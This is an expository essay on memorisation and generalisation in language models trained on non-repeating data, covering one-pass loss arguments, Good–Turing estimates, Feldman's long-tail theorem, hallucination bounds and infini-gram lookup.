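# Generalisation and memorisation in models trained on data that never repeats

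## What does training without repetition reward?

A language model is a program that reads text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability at every point in a passage. The first and largest stage of its training is pretraining, in which the model predicts the next token throughout an enormous body of text. An optimisation procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to improve these predictions.

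The measure of a prediction is the loss. If the model gave probability p to the token that really came next, the loss on that token is −log₂ p bits: one bit for a probability of one half, three bits for one in eight, nothing at all for certainty. A model's loss on a text is the average over its tokens, and lower is better. (Many papers use the natural logarithm and count in nats. A nat is about 1.44 bits.)

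To lower the loss, the procedure computes a gradient, which lists how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly. A gradient update then shifts all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate sets the size of the step. In practice, each update uses the average gradient over a batch of examples. *Practical Recommendations for Gradient-Based Training of Deep Architectures* (Bengio, 2012) describes the usual routine of the time, which was to train for many epochs, each a complete sweep through a finite training set.

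Developers of large language models mostly dropped that routine in pretraining, because text was plentiful and computation was scarcer. According to *The Coverage Principle* (2025), training that aims for the best model from a fixed amount of computation typically makes one pass or less over the corpus. In one-pass training, each example is used for only one update.

When training data never repeats, remembering a particular example seems useful only if something like it appears again. A proof supports this under certain conditions. The proof does not establish that only general algorithms would help, or that one-pass training must therefore produce them.

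### Kinds of memorisation

Broadly, a model memorises a training example when it stores information about that example that can't be inferred from the general patterns in the data. Researchers measure memorisation in several ways, which can give quite different results.

*The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) defines verbatim memorisation as the exact reproduction of training data. It is easy to test for, but the results can easily be misread because a model can also produce a passage that was simply predictable. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) reports that OLMo 2 32B, an openly documented language model, reproduced the ten-token endings of Wikipedia passages outside its training data about 24% as often as those of passages inside it.

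Counterfactual memorisation is the difference between a model's performance on a text when the text was in its training data and when it was not. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) estimated it by training 400 models per dataset, each on a random quarter of the documents, and comparing the accuracy on each document of models trained with and without it. A news item set entirely in capitals scored 0.65. Stock-option notices written from a template scored about 0.04, because models trained without a particular notice had still been trained on many near-copies. Making this comparison can substantially lower an estimate of memorisation. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) found that OLMo-3-32B completed 1.6% of a set of training functions almost word for word, but a reference model completed 1.2%, and only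 0.5% of the functions met the counterfactual test.

Unintended memorisation expresses the same idea in bits. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the information a trained model holds about its particular dataset beyond what a model of the general source would supply. This is H(X | Θ) − H(X | Θ, Θ̂), where H is uncertainty in bits, X the data, Θ the true source and Θ̂ the trained model. The paper gives the example of a training text that contains the question "What is 2¹⁰⁰?" and its 31-digit answer. A model that outputs those digits may have stored them, or it may be able to multiply. The digits count as unintended memorisation only if the model stored them.

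### Lookup tables, patterns and algorithms

Suppose a model has to complete sums such as 47 + 38. A lookup table of the sums it has seen can answer only those. A general algorithm, such as adding column by column and carrying, gives the right answer for every such sum, including ones nobody has written down.

Shallow statistical patterns, or correlations that usually hold, fall between a lookup table and an algorithm. When adding, for example, two numbers close to 37 and 48 tend to have a sum in the eighties, and numbers ending in 7 and 8 have a sum ending in 5. These patterns carry over to new sums but fail on awkward cases, such as when a carry has to pass through a long row of nines. A test on unseen examples therefore exposes a lookup table quickly, but it may not distinguish a good heuristic from an algorithm unless it includes awkward cases or somebody examines the network's internal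 workings.

### The one-pass argument

Let z₁, z₂, z₃, … be training examples drawn independently from the same source, and let θᵢ₋₁ be the model's parameters after i − 1 updates. At step i, the procedure computes the loss of the model with parameters θᵢ₋₁ on zᵢ before it updates the parameters.

The parameters θᵢ₋₁ depend on the earlier examples and on nothing else. The new example zᵢ is independent of all of them. From the model's side it is therefore no different from a test example, and its expected loss is

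E[loss of θᵢ₋₁ on zᵢ] = L(θᵢ₋₁),

where L is the population loss, the loss one would expect on a new example from the source. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, give this as a step in a longer proof. Practitioners had relied on it for years. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted their well-known rules for balancing model size against data to the training losses of more than 400 models, and treated the smoothed training loss as an unbiased estimate of test loss because the training runs used fewer tokens than the corpus contained.

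The loss on a fresh example equals the population loss on average, and Bengio showed that the same is true of its gradient. A model trained on data that never repeats is therefore descending on "what we really care about: generalization error". This fails when data repeats, because by the second epoch the parameters already depend on the training examples. The model can then push its training loss towards zero by storing answers, while its loss on new examples stays the same or gets worse.

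When data never repeats, storing an example can lower the later training loss only through later examples that share something with it. A small step of plain gradient descent on an example with gradient g changes the loss on another example, with gradient g′, by roughly −ε g·g′, where ε is the learning rate. The two examples share something in this sense if their gradients point in similar directions, so that learning one lowers the loss on the other. If the gradients are at right angles, the step leaves the other example's loss roughly unchanged, and if they point in opposing directions, it raises that loss.

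How much an example helps therefore depends on the rest of the distribution. Donoway and colleagues work through the two extremes. If a learner is choosing among 1,024 possible rules and an example fits only one of them, that example removes ten bits of uncertainty about the rule, and the learner benefits on every input the rule governs. But if a rule saves Δ bits on a fraction π of inputs and nothing elsewhere, learning it lowers the average loss by only π × Δ. Saving one bit on one input in a thousand lowers the average loss by a thousandth of a bit. Each such gain is small, but rare items can together make up a large share of a distribution.

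The proof assumes that examples are drawn independently, which still allows duplicates. If a source often produces the same sentence, such as a licence notice or a proverb, independent draws will contain it many times, and the equation above still holds. Remembering the sentence then lowers the population loss too, because new text will also contain it. A corpus with no two identical documents can still be full of paraphrases and quotations, so whether its data repeats depends on what counts as a repeat. Real streams are also not independent. Bengio noted that examples collected as they arrive are correlated with their neighbours, and recommended shuffling them. A model that reads ten reports of one event in a row can lower its training loss by remembering the first, even if that memory is of little use for predicting text in general.

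### The same argument as compression

A technique called arithmetic coding uses a model's predictions to compress text into a file from which one can recover it exactly. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) explains that the length of this file is the model's total loss on the text, to within a couple of bits, so lowering the loss means shortening the file.

A model can also learn while it compresses. In Donoway and colleagues' version, Alice wants to send Bob the labels of a dataset whose inputs he already has. Both start with the same untrained model and training procedure. Alice encodes the first label using the model's current probabilities, Bob decodes it, and both perform the identical update. They repeat this for each remaining label. The number of bits Alice sends equals the sum of the losses along the way, and Bob ends up with the labels and an exact copy of the trained model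 without receiving any parameters. Statisticians call this a prequential code, from "predictive sequential". For a language model, the tokens of the text replace the labels, and the area under the training curve of a one-pass run is the length of a code for the whole training text.

Deep networks do well by this standard. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) used the code to compress the labels of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, to 4.1 kilobits, about a fiftieth of their uncompressed length. The network it used classified 99.5% of test images correctly.

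Training without repetition does not reward memorisation by itself, because Alice has to send each label before either model can store it. Suppose the labels are coin flips. Sending a thousand of them takes a thousand bits, and even if the model memorises every one, sending the next thousand takes another thousand bits. Donoway and colleagues build their central quantity on this comparison. It is the number of bits Alice sent for n examples minus the number she would need to send n new ones using the finished model. For random labels, the expected difference is zero, however much the model is trained.

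One can also subtract the bits the finished model would need to encode the same training examples again. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) calls this difference the regret of the code and interprets it as the extra bits needed to describe the model's parameters along with the data. The regret can be larger than Donoway and colleagues' quantity, and the excess is exactly the finished model's total advantage on its own training data over new data. Memory of particular examples shows up in this excess. The one-pass equation doesn't limit it, because that equation covers the model before each update, not the final model's performance on text it has already seen.

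*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses the area between the loss curve and the final loss as a rough estimate of how much structure a model has learned from its data. The area is almost zero for random data, because the loss never falls, and small for very simple data, because the loss falls at once and then stays flat. It is large only when the loss keeps falling for a long time. A more rigorous method in the same paper usually gives figures several times smaller, although the two methods tend to rank datasets similarly.

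### What the argument leaves open

The same first-order approximation that describes transfer between examples also shows how an update affects the example that produced it. A gradient step of size ε changes the loss on that example by about −ε‖g‖², where g is the gradient. Unless the gradient is zero, a small enough step therefore improves the model's prediction of that example, whether or not anything like it appears again. One-pass training gives no lasting reward for a useless memory, but it doesn't stop the memory from forming, and the memory remains until later updates happen to overwrite it.

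Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, measured these traces directly. They ran finished models over their training batches in the original order and recorded the loss on each. The models did about as well on early batches as on text they had never seen, but they did better on batches from a later stretch, even in runs with no repetition. This produced a valley in the loss curve, which would have been flat if the models had retained nothing in particular or had retained everything equally. Batches that arrived when the learning rate was close to zero left little trace. The valley was about equally deep in small and large models with the same ratio of training tokens to parameters, and it grew shallower as that ratio rose.

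The loss depends only on the probabilities a model assigns, not on the procedure that produces them. A heuristic for addition might match the exact algorithm except on one problem in a thousand, where its loss is ten bits higher. Replacing it with the algorithm would lower the average loss by only a hundredth of a bit. That puts weak pressure on the model to learn the algorithm, and many other improvements will lower the loss more. If the heuristic never fails on the training distribution, there is no such pressure, and a million more fresh examples from the same distribution will not create any.

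Training can fail to find a general rule even when it would reward one. Finzi and colleagues trained models on elementary cellular automata. These are rows of cells, each on or off, in which a fixed table sets every cell's next state from its present state and those of its two neighbours. The models received a random row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. There are 2⁶⁴ possible starting rows, so accidental repeats are extremely unlikely, and in every case a program of a few lines gives the exact answer. The models quickly reached near-perfect prediction for the table known as rule 15, and they improved slowly but continually for rule 54. They made no progress on rule 30, where lookup was useless but the general algorithm would have greatly reduced their loss. In a separate test with only eight steps of rule 30, a transformer (the standard architecture of language models)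 reached the best possible loss, so the obstacle seems to be the length of the computation more than the rule itself.

These cases show that training on data without duplicates does not guarantee that a model learns a general rule. An experiment on images gave an early reason to doubt that such data are necessary.

### The Deep Bootstrap experiment

In *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020) compared two ways of training the same image classifier. In the "Real World", the network trained on the same 50,000 images for 100 epochs. In the "Ideal World", it trained on 5 million different images, seeing each one once. Everything else was identical, including the architecture, batch size, learning-rate schedule and number of updates.

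No standard collection of small labelled photographs was big enough for the Ideal World, so the experiments used synthetic images. An image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, produced 6 million new pictures in the same style, and a classifier with 98.5% accuracy labelled them. The main measure was the soft error, which is one minus the probability the network assigns to the correct label.

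Test errors in the two worlds stayed close for a convolutional network, a fully connected network and a vision transformer, even though the Real World networks fitted their 50,000 training images far better than new ones. Nakkiran and colleagues then sampled 500 random convolutional architectures, with 70,000 to 5.5 million parameters, and found that test errors in the two worlds were often within 3% of each other. They also compared a convolutional network with a fully connected one that could represent everything the first could. Both fitted the 50,000 images almost perfectly, but the convolutional network did much better on new images. It had the same advantage in the Ideal World, where it learned faster. In their account, a network that generalises well from limited data is mostly one that learns quickly from unlimited data.

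Networks that saw each image a hundred times memorised their training images, but they still did nearly as well on new images as networks that never saw an image twice. Two features of the set-up made the difference between repeated and fresh data a little smaller than it sounds. The networks in the main comparison saw randomly cropped and flipped versions of each picture, so the repeats were seldom exact. The 5 million fresh pictures all came from a generator trained on a much smaller set of originals, which may have made them less varied than 5 million photographs would be.

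Once a Real World network's training error fell below about 1%, the network nearly stopped changing, while its Ideal World counterpart kept improving. Nakkiran and colleagues ended their comparisons at that point, so their claim covers only the period when the network was still learning from the reused data. The gap between the two worlds was also wider with small training sets and without cropping and flipping, and it could be large even in linear regression.

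The test loss separated drastically even where the soft error did not. Long training on the same images made the networks' weights grow and their predictions more confident, on both new and old images, and a confident mistake adds a lot to the loss. Language models are usually judged by test loss, yet a few repetitions seem harmless for them. Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to four passes over the same text give a loss close to that from an equal amount of fresh text. *Amortized Nonlinear Variable Selection with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2026) used this finding to justify its own limit of four passes.

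## When does remembering one example help to predict another?

Suppose a model has read one document that gives a violinist's birthday as 4 March, and has stored the date. The memory lowers its loss only on later text that mentions the same birthday. If a new document does so with probability p, and recalling the date saves Δ bits compared with guessing it, the memory lowers the average loss by

p × Δ bits per document.

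Donoway and colleagues' formula for the value of a rule that helps on a fraction of inputs has the same form. The saving Δ depends on how well the model could have guessed the answer without recalling it. With 365 equally likely dates, perfect recall saves log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits. If general patterns in the text had already narrowed the answer to two equally likely dates, recall would save only one bit.

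A memory also uses some of the model's capacity, which is the most information about its training data that the model can store. If the memory takes up c bits, its expected benefit per bit is p × Δ / c. A model with spare capacity benefits from any memory that might prove useful, but a full model benefits only if the new memory has a higher expected benefit per bit than whatever it displaces.

Estimating p is the hard part. We can't just assume that a fact that appeared once in n documents has probability 1/n. If every fact's probability equalled its share of the documents so far, those probabilities would add up to one and leave nothing for facts that have yet to appear.

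### The Good–Turing estimate

Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked on this problem at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, in the 1940s, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023). They wanted to estimate the missing mass, which is the part of a population that a sample fails to cover (Skorski, *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator*, 2021). Their estimate is the share of the sample made up of singletons, or items that occur exactly once.

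To see why this works, we can remove one document at random from a corpus of n and treat it as new. Its fact is missing from the remaining documents exactly when it occurred only once in the full corpus. If N₁ facts occur once, the chance is N₁/n. The same reasoning covers facts that occur once in the training data, because the removed document's fact occurs once among the others exactly when it occurred twice in the full corpus. If N₂ facts occur twice, they account for 2N₂ documents, so the chance is 2N₂/n.

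If a corpus of 1,000,000 documents with one fact each has 300,000 facts that occur once and 80,000 that occur twice, about 30% of new documents will concern facts that the corpus lacks. About 16% (2 × 80,000 / 1,000,000) will concern facts it contains exactly once, and the remaining 54% will concern facts it contains at least twice.

The 300,000 singletons share that 16% between them, so each has a probability of about 0.53 in a million, roughly half the naive figure of 1/n. If recalling a fact saves 10 bits when it comes up, recalling all the singletons saves an average of 1.6 bits per document, and recalling just one saves about 0.000005 bits. A rule that saves 0.01 bits on every document saves as much as recalling about 1,900 singletons.

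The rule is worth far more than any one memorised fact, but all the facts together are worth 160 times as much as the rule. What a model should store depends on its capacity. If each fact takes up 10 bits, storing all the singletons takes 3 million bits, and the rule is the better use of space if it fits into about 19,000 bits. A model with enough room for everything should learn both the rule and the facts.

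Now suppose that the 300,000 singletons are random 128-bit strings, such as encryption keys. The number of singletons is the same, but no key turns up twice by chance, so N₂ is zero and remembering the keys has no value. We can use the share of singletons to estimate how much future data will be new, but we need the number of items that occur twice to judge whether the singletons are worth remembering.

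When documents are independent, the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is very reliable. Its error shrinks roughly as 1/√n whatever the distribution, so with a million documents the error is a fraction of a percentage point. Text fits the independence assumption less well, because a news event produces many related documents in a short time. *Just Wing It* (2024) studies sequences in which each item depends on the one before it, and notes that Good–Turing is known to work on such data only under restrictive conditions.

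Deduplication causes a different problem. If a developer removes every repeated fact from the corpus in the example, every remaining fact is a singleton. The formula then gives a missing mass of 100%, which implies that remembering any of these facts doesn't help prediction. That is correct for further documents from the same deduplicated collection, but wrong for ordinary text, where the same facts recur. Training on deduplicated data can therefore fail to reward remembering facts that would be useful later.

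### Competition for capacity

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, compare a language model to a traveller packing a knapsack of fixed size. The ideal model fills its capacity with the knowledge that lowers the loss most per unit of capacity. If a kind of knowledge appears slightly too rarely to lower the loss as much per unit as other knowledge does, the model should store almost none of it, and a small increase in its frequency can make nearly all of it worth storing.

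They tested this by training Pythia models, a family of openly available language models, on ordinary web text mixed with synthetic biographies. Each biography gave an invented person's birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer, in sentences whose order and wording varied between exposures. In a model with 70 million parameters, recall of 320,000 biographies stayed near zero until they made up more than about a quarter of the training mix. A model with 410 million parameters, trained with 1.28 million biographies, recalled almost none of the facts when biographies made up 30% of the mix, but about 80% of them at 40%.

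Gu and colleagues kept the biographies at 20% of the mix and trained the smaller model until each person had appeared about 3,000 times, but the model still recalled almost nothing. The formula predicts this, because more training increases the number of exposures but leaves p unchanged, and p determines whether a fact is worth the space it takes up. Randomly removing some of the biographies raised p for the rest, and the models then memorised more people in total.

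Gu and colleagues found the same threshold for a general rule. In a collection of mathematical web pages, they replaced every document containing the word "slope" with exercises on finding the slope between two points. They drew new coordinates each time from about 100 million possible combinations, so memorising individual answers would have been of little use. Models still failed to learn the calculation when the exercises were too rare in the training mix or the model was too small. Non-repeating examples of a rule compete for capacity just as facts do, so a model may not learn the rule.

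The theory assumes a fully trained model that uses its capacity optimally. Real training might also fail on rare material because of optimisation problems. But the theory predicts that the critical share changes with model size as a power law, and this held for both the synthetic biographies and real facts from Wikipedia. That is hard to explain without some form of competition for capacity.

### Feldman's long-tail theorem

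The best image classifiers fit nearly all of their training labels, including those of odd or mislabelled examples. According to standard theories of learning, a good learner avoids memorising such examples. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, proposed that classifiers memorise them because this improves accuracy on new images.

In Feldman's model, the data consist of N subpopulations. Pictures of birds, for instance, divide into many combinations of species, pose and background. Every member of a subpopulation has the same label, and for many subpopulations the learner can't infer that label from other subpopulations. The learner isn't given the frequency of each subpopulation, only a list of possible frequencies. The model assigns each subpopulation a frequency at random from this list, then rescales the frequencies so that they add up to one.

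The learner then receives n examples. For any learning algorithm, the theorem gives

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of singletons the learner gets wrong).

There are similar terms for subpopulations that occur twice, three times and so on. The lowest achievable error is that of the best algorithm working from the same n examples, so the theorem doesn't compare the learner with an ideal that already knows the answers. The cost of each singleton is

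τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹],

where α is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation. This is the average frequency of a subpopulation, given that it appeared exactly once in the sample. A learner that gets its label wrong will make a mistake whenever the subpopulation comes up, so its expected loss of accuracy is that frequency. In other words, τ₁ is the p of the value formula. The Good–Turing estimate of it is 2N₂/(n × N₁), which gave 0.53/n in the worked example.

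Feldman calculated the extra error from not memorising singletons under a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common item is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. Many collections of words and images roughly follow this pattern. With 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples, τ₁ is about 0.47/n, and singletons make up about 17% of the sample. A learner that guesses their labels among ten classes has an error about 7 percentage points above the minimum of about 15%.

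The effect is large because a Zipf distribution gives about the same total probability to each doubling of rank. Items ranked from 1,000 to 2,000, for example, have about the same total probability as those ranked from 10,000 to 20,000. A good share of the probability therefore always belongs to items with a frequency near 1/n, which here are those around rank 4,400. Such items often appear just once in the sample, but each is likely to appear again within the next n examples.

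Other singletons come from subpopulations so rare that they will practically never recur. Feldman calls these outliers, and calls the useful ones atypical. A learner that has seen only one example of each can't tell them apart, so it has to memorise the outliers as well to benefit from the atypical examples. The argument extends to labels that may be wrong. A learner should still fit a singleton's label if it is more probable than any alternative, and the extra error from not fitting it is proportional to its lead in probability over the alternatives.

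A learner loses little accuracy by ignoring singletons when no subpopulation has a frequency near 1/n. If every subpopulation is either common enough to appear many times or has a frequency below 1/(2n²), the sample can still be full of singletons, but ignoring all of them lowers accuracy by at most 1/n. The random keys were an extreme case of this. A learner also doesn't need to memorise a singleton if it can infer the label from a pattern in the rest of the data.

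Real photographs and sentences almost never recur exactly, so Feldman extended the theorem to subpopulations with many different members. The extension requires what Feldman calls coupling, which means that a learner's prediction on one member tends to match its prediction on the others. The weaker the coupling, the less error a missed singleton adds. This is a serious condition for a language model, because a model that can complete a sentence about a person's birthplace only in its original wording gains nothing when another writer words the fact differently.

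### A test on images

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on three image collections. They measured each training image's counterfactual memorisation, and its influence on each test image, by comparing networks trained with and without that training image. Removing the images one at a time would have required millions of training runs, so they trained 2,000 networks on random 70% subsets of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and 4,000 on subsets of each of the other two collections.

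About 32% of the ImageNet training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them all lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number of random images. The difference is modest, but the memorised group included mislabelled pictures and outliers as well as useful rare examples, as the theory predicts.

Pairs of images provide stronger evidence. Feldman and Zhang looked for memorised training images that raised the accuracy on a test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. In ImageNet they found 1,641 such pairs, which included 1,462 test images, or 2.9% of the test set. Of these test images, 1,298 were each paired with only one training image. In CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny pictures in 100 classes, the pairs included 8.9% of the test images. MNIST, whose handwritten digits vary much less, had only 35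 pairs.

They then removed from CIFAR-100 every training image that belonged to a pair, and average test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. Remembering those training images had helped almost only with the few test images in the pairs, where accuracy fell from 72% to 45%. This drop accounted for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost overall.

Some of this influence came from flaws in the datasets. Pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, and CIFAR-100 is known to contain many near-duplicates. But more than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and most of those pairs showed different subjects that looked alike.

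### From labels to text

In Feldman's theorem, a learner has to reproduce a label, which may be a single bit, whereas a language model has to predict the text itself. Recalling a date or a name saves more bits than recalling a yes-or-no label, so each memory can be more useful to a language model. But neighbouring text usually gives away part of the answer, and the theorem's full penalty for not memorising applies only where the rest of the data doesn't help. The theorem also puts no limit on the learner's memory, so a language model that has run out of capacity may have to give up many singletons that an unlimited learner would keep.

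*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) describes itself as the first to test the long-tail theory on language tasks. It estimates memorisation with influence functions, which approximate the effect of removing a training example without having to retrain the model.

In *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) extended the theory from labels to whole examples. They proved that in some tasks, including a simplified version of language modelling, an accurate learner has to store details that are irrelevant to any future prediction.

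In this task, each subpopulation has its own reference string of d random bits. Each example contains the beginning of one subpopulation's string, cut off at a random point and with some of the bits corrupted. The learner receives this noisy prefix, the subpopulation's name and the next bit, which may also be corrupted. At test time it receives another noisy prefix and has to predict the bit that follows. The examples are like quotations of a poem by people who recite it from memory, each stopping at a different line and making different mistakes.

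Suppose the learner has seen only one prefix from a subpopulation. The test could stop at any position, so any bit of that prefix could be the answer. The learner also can't tell which bits are corrupt without a second copy to compare. To predict as well as possible, it must keep the whole prefix, including the errors.

Brown and colleagues measured the resulting unintended memorisation, treating the true reference strings as known. The only other information in an example is where it ends and which bits are wrong, and this is irrelevant to the task. When there are as many subpopulations as examples, all equally likely, about 37% of the examples are singletons, meaning that no other example comes from the same subpopulation. The proof shows that, as the learner's error approaches the minimum, the model must contain almost all of the irrelevant information about the singletons.

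For strings of 1,000 bits, a prefix is about 500 bits long on average. If a tenth of those bits are wrong, recording which ones takes about 235 bits. A near-optimal learner has to store nearly all of that information for every singleton, apart from a correction that matters less as the strings get longer. Brown and colleagues ran an experiment on a related task, in which a learner had to name the source of a partly random string. By querying trained classifiers, they recovered over 97% of the bits of singleton examples on average.

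The requirement to memorise depends on a shortage of data. With N equally likely subpopulations, a sample well above N log N examples will probably contain no singletons, and the learner can then compare copies and discard the errors. The proof assumes that the reference strings have nothing in common, which Brown and colleagues call a significant simplification for language. A reader who knows English can correct many mistakes in a poem after seeing it once, because its words and grammar are familiar from other texts. Brown and colleagues expect weaker versions of the result to hold without this assumption, provided that examples mix useful and irrelevant detail and the learner can't separate them.

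### More examples, less memorisation

In *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025) worked out how quickly the need to remember irrelevant detail falls as examples accumulate. Their learner sees k points from a cluster, each with d coordinates, and must decide whether a new point belongs to that cluster or to background noise.

Their proof traces information from a future test point to the training examples and then to the model. The test point and the training examples come from the same cluster, so each carries a little information about the other, but only a little. Suppose at most a fraction ρ of the information the model retains about the training examples is also about the test point. A useful prediction needs a fixed amount of information about the test point, so the model must retain at least about 1/ρ times that amount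 about the training examples. The excess memorisation is what remains after subtracting the information about the cluster itself.

With one example, the excess is on the order of d bits. For clusters whose points scatter around a centre in a bell-shaped distribution, it falls to about d/k with k examples. Ten examples cut it to about a tenth because the learner can store something close to their average, which contains little information about any one of them. In another task, where each cluster fixes a few coordinates and leaves the rest random, the excess is about d/2²ᵏ, so five examples cut it about 250-fold compared with one. Simple algorithms achieve these figures up to logarithmic factors, at least while k is small enough relative to d.

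The examples have to be independent draws from the cluster. Ten exact copies of a document contain no more information than one copy, while ten reports of the same event by different writers let a learner separate the event from the wording. Varied restatements are therefore much more useful than duplicates for avoiding memorisation.

Feldman and colleagues argue that language models face many such problems, because they predict the next token by representing similar contexts as nearby points, and many of the resulting clusters have few examples. The analogy is plausible, but they did not measure the clusters in a language model. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) also says it is unclear how far the settings used in these proofs that memorisation is necessary extend to typical datasets.

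Remembering an example can also help when only part of it recurs. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) analyses a simple mathematical model in which each example combines several features, some of them rare. A learner that fits all its training data can recover the effect of every feature that appears often enough, and of a good share of the rarer ones. It can then make predictions for combinations that never occurred in training. In such cases, p in the value formula should be the chance that the feature recurs, which may be far higher than the chance that the whole example does.

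### Singleton facts and hallucination

The Good–Turing estimate also implies a limit on how much memory can help a language model. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved that a model which predicts text well must hallucinate (produce plausible but false statements) at a rate linked to the share of facts in its training data that appear only once.

They consider arbitrary facts that nobody could work out from other facts, such as what someone had for lunch last Tuesday. Each training document contains at most one such fact, all of these facts are true, and the documents are independent. False statements of the same kind vastly outnumber true ones. The model generates text without a prompt, and it is calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability have that same average frequency in real text.

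In the worked example, 30% of new documents concern facts that the corpus lacks. A calibrated model must therefore give at least about 30% of its probability to statements that it hasn't seen. It can't tell which of those are true, and nearly all of them are false, so about 30% of the facts it generates will be hallucinations. In general,

hallucination rate ≥ N₁/n − miscalibration − small corrections,

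with a probability of at least 99%. For a million documents, the correction for sampling error is 0.7 percentage points. Another correction depends on the ratio of true to false statements and is usually tiny.

The bound on these errors applies even to a model that remembers every training fact perfectly, because it depends on the probability of facts that the model never encountered. A model that only recited its training documents would make no false statements, but it would be badly miscalibrated and would predict new text poorly.

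The bound doesn't cover systematic facts such as 572 < 120,523, since a model that has learned to compare numbers can compare pairs it has never seen. Kalai and Vempala also find no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about facts that usually appear several times, such as references to published articles. When a model gets those wrong, the cause must be something else, such as limited capacity. The bound therefore applies only to facts that a general algorithm can't work out and the training data don't contain.

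Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extended the result to models that answer prompts and may reply "I don't know" in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They count the prompts that receive an answer other than "I don't know" exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts occur once, a base model (one that has only been pretrained) should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. They also describe an efficient calibrated algorithm with an error rate almost as low as this bound.

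The constants in their theorem are fairly loose for small samples. With a million training examples, 30% of them singletons, and 364 wrong dates for each birthday, the theorem guarantees only that a calibrated model errs at least about 18% of the time, while their algorithm errs at most about 31% of the time. With a billion examples, the lower bound rises to about 29%.

Kalai and colleagues stress that not every system has to hallucinate. A program that used a database of answers and a calculator, and otherwise replied "I don't know", would never hallucinate. But it would be a poor model of ordinary text, and pretraining selects for good models of text.

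Miao and Kearns (2025) tested this relationship in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* by training thousands of bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, on sets of 10,000 film records listing actors, title, director, genre and year. They varied the share of singletons from 0% to 100% by changing how often each record occurred. As the share increased, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to 50%. It didn't reach 100% because the models also became less calibrated, and the bound subtracts miscalibration.

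Miao and Kearns then deliberately miscalibrated the models by repeating a small part of the training data, sometimes only 5%. Repetition shifted probability towards statements the models had already seen and away from new combinations. In tests that included transformers fine-tuned on biographies, this cut hallucination by up to 40% without lowering accuracy. They conclude that developers should not always remove duplicates.

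## How much of new text has the model already seen?

The Good–Turing estimate works for separate items such as birthdays, but ordinary prose doesn't divide neatly into items, and a new sentence may consist entirely of phrases that appeared in the training data. A more direct test is to build a lookup table from a huge corpus and count how often it gives the right next token in text from outside that corpus.

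### Looking up the longest match

An n-gram is a run of n tokens. An n-gram model predicts the next token by searching its corpus for the preceding n − 1 tokens and counting what came after them. If "educated at Trinity" occurs 200 times and "College" follows it 150 times, the model gives "College" a probability of 0.75.

A small n leaves out useful context, but a large n makes the table of counts enormous. Even for 5-grams, a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens would need a table of 28 terabytes, and most n-gram models have stopped at five. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) removed the limit by storing the corpus itself with a suffix array, which is a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. All the occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in the list, like words with the same first letters in a dictionary. To count them, the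 program finds the first and last by repeatedly halving the range it searches, which takes a few hundredths of a second at most. Liu and colleagues indexed 5 trillion tokens this way.

To predict a token, the program finds the longest stretch of text immediately before it that also occurs in the corpus, and uses whatever came next there. If the last 15 tokens occur somewhere in the corpus but the last 16 don't, it uses the last 15.

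The accuracy tests used 360 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of web pages, books, code and email. Liu and colleagues first removed training documents that overlapped heavily with the test documents. The program gave the true next token a probability above one half 47% of the time, compared with 29% for a 5-gram model built from the same data. When the matching context was at least 15 tokens long, the program was right more than 75% of the time. For over half of all tokens, the corpus contained only one continuation of the longest match, and that continuation was correct 75% of the time.

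Many of these successes are easy, such as finishing words that span several tokens, like "hippopotamus", or completing stock phrases and names that have already begun. The program is poor at predicting the first token of a name, which usually requires knowing a fact. It would also be useless as a language model on its own because it often gives the true token a probability of zero. Since −log₂ 0 is infinite, one such mistake makes the average loss infinite.

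Liu and colleagues therefore mixed its predictions with those of neural language models. They report the results as perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the loss in bits per token. A model with a perplexity of 4 is as uncertain, on average, as if choosing among four equally likely tokens. When the lookup covered 1.8 trillion tokens, mixing lowered the test perplexity of Meta's large model Llama-2 70B from 4.65 to 3.95. This cut its loss of 2.2 bits per token by about 0.24 bits.

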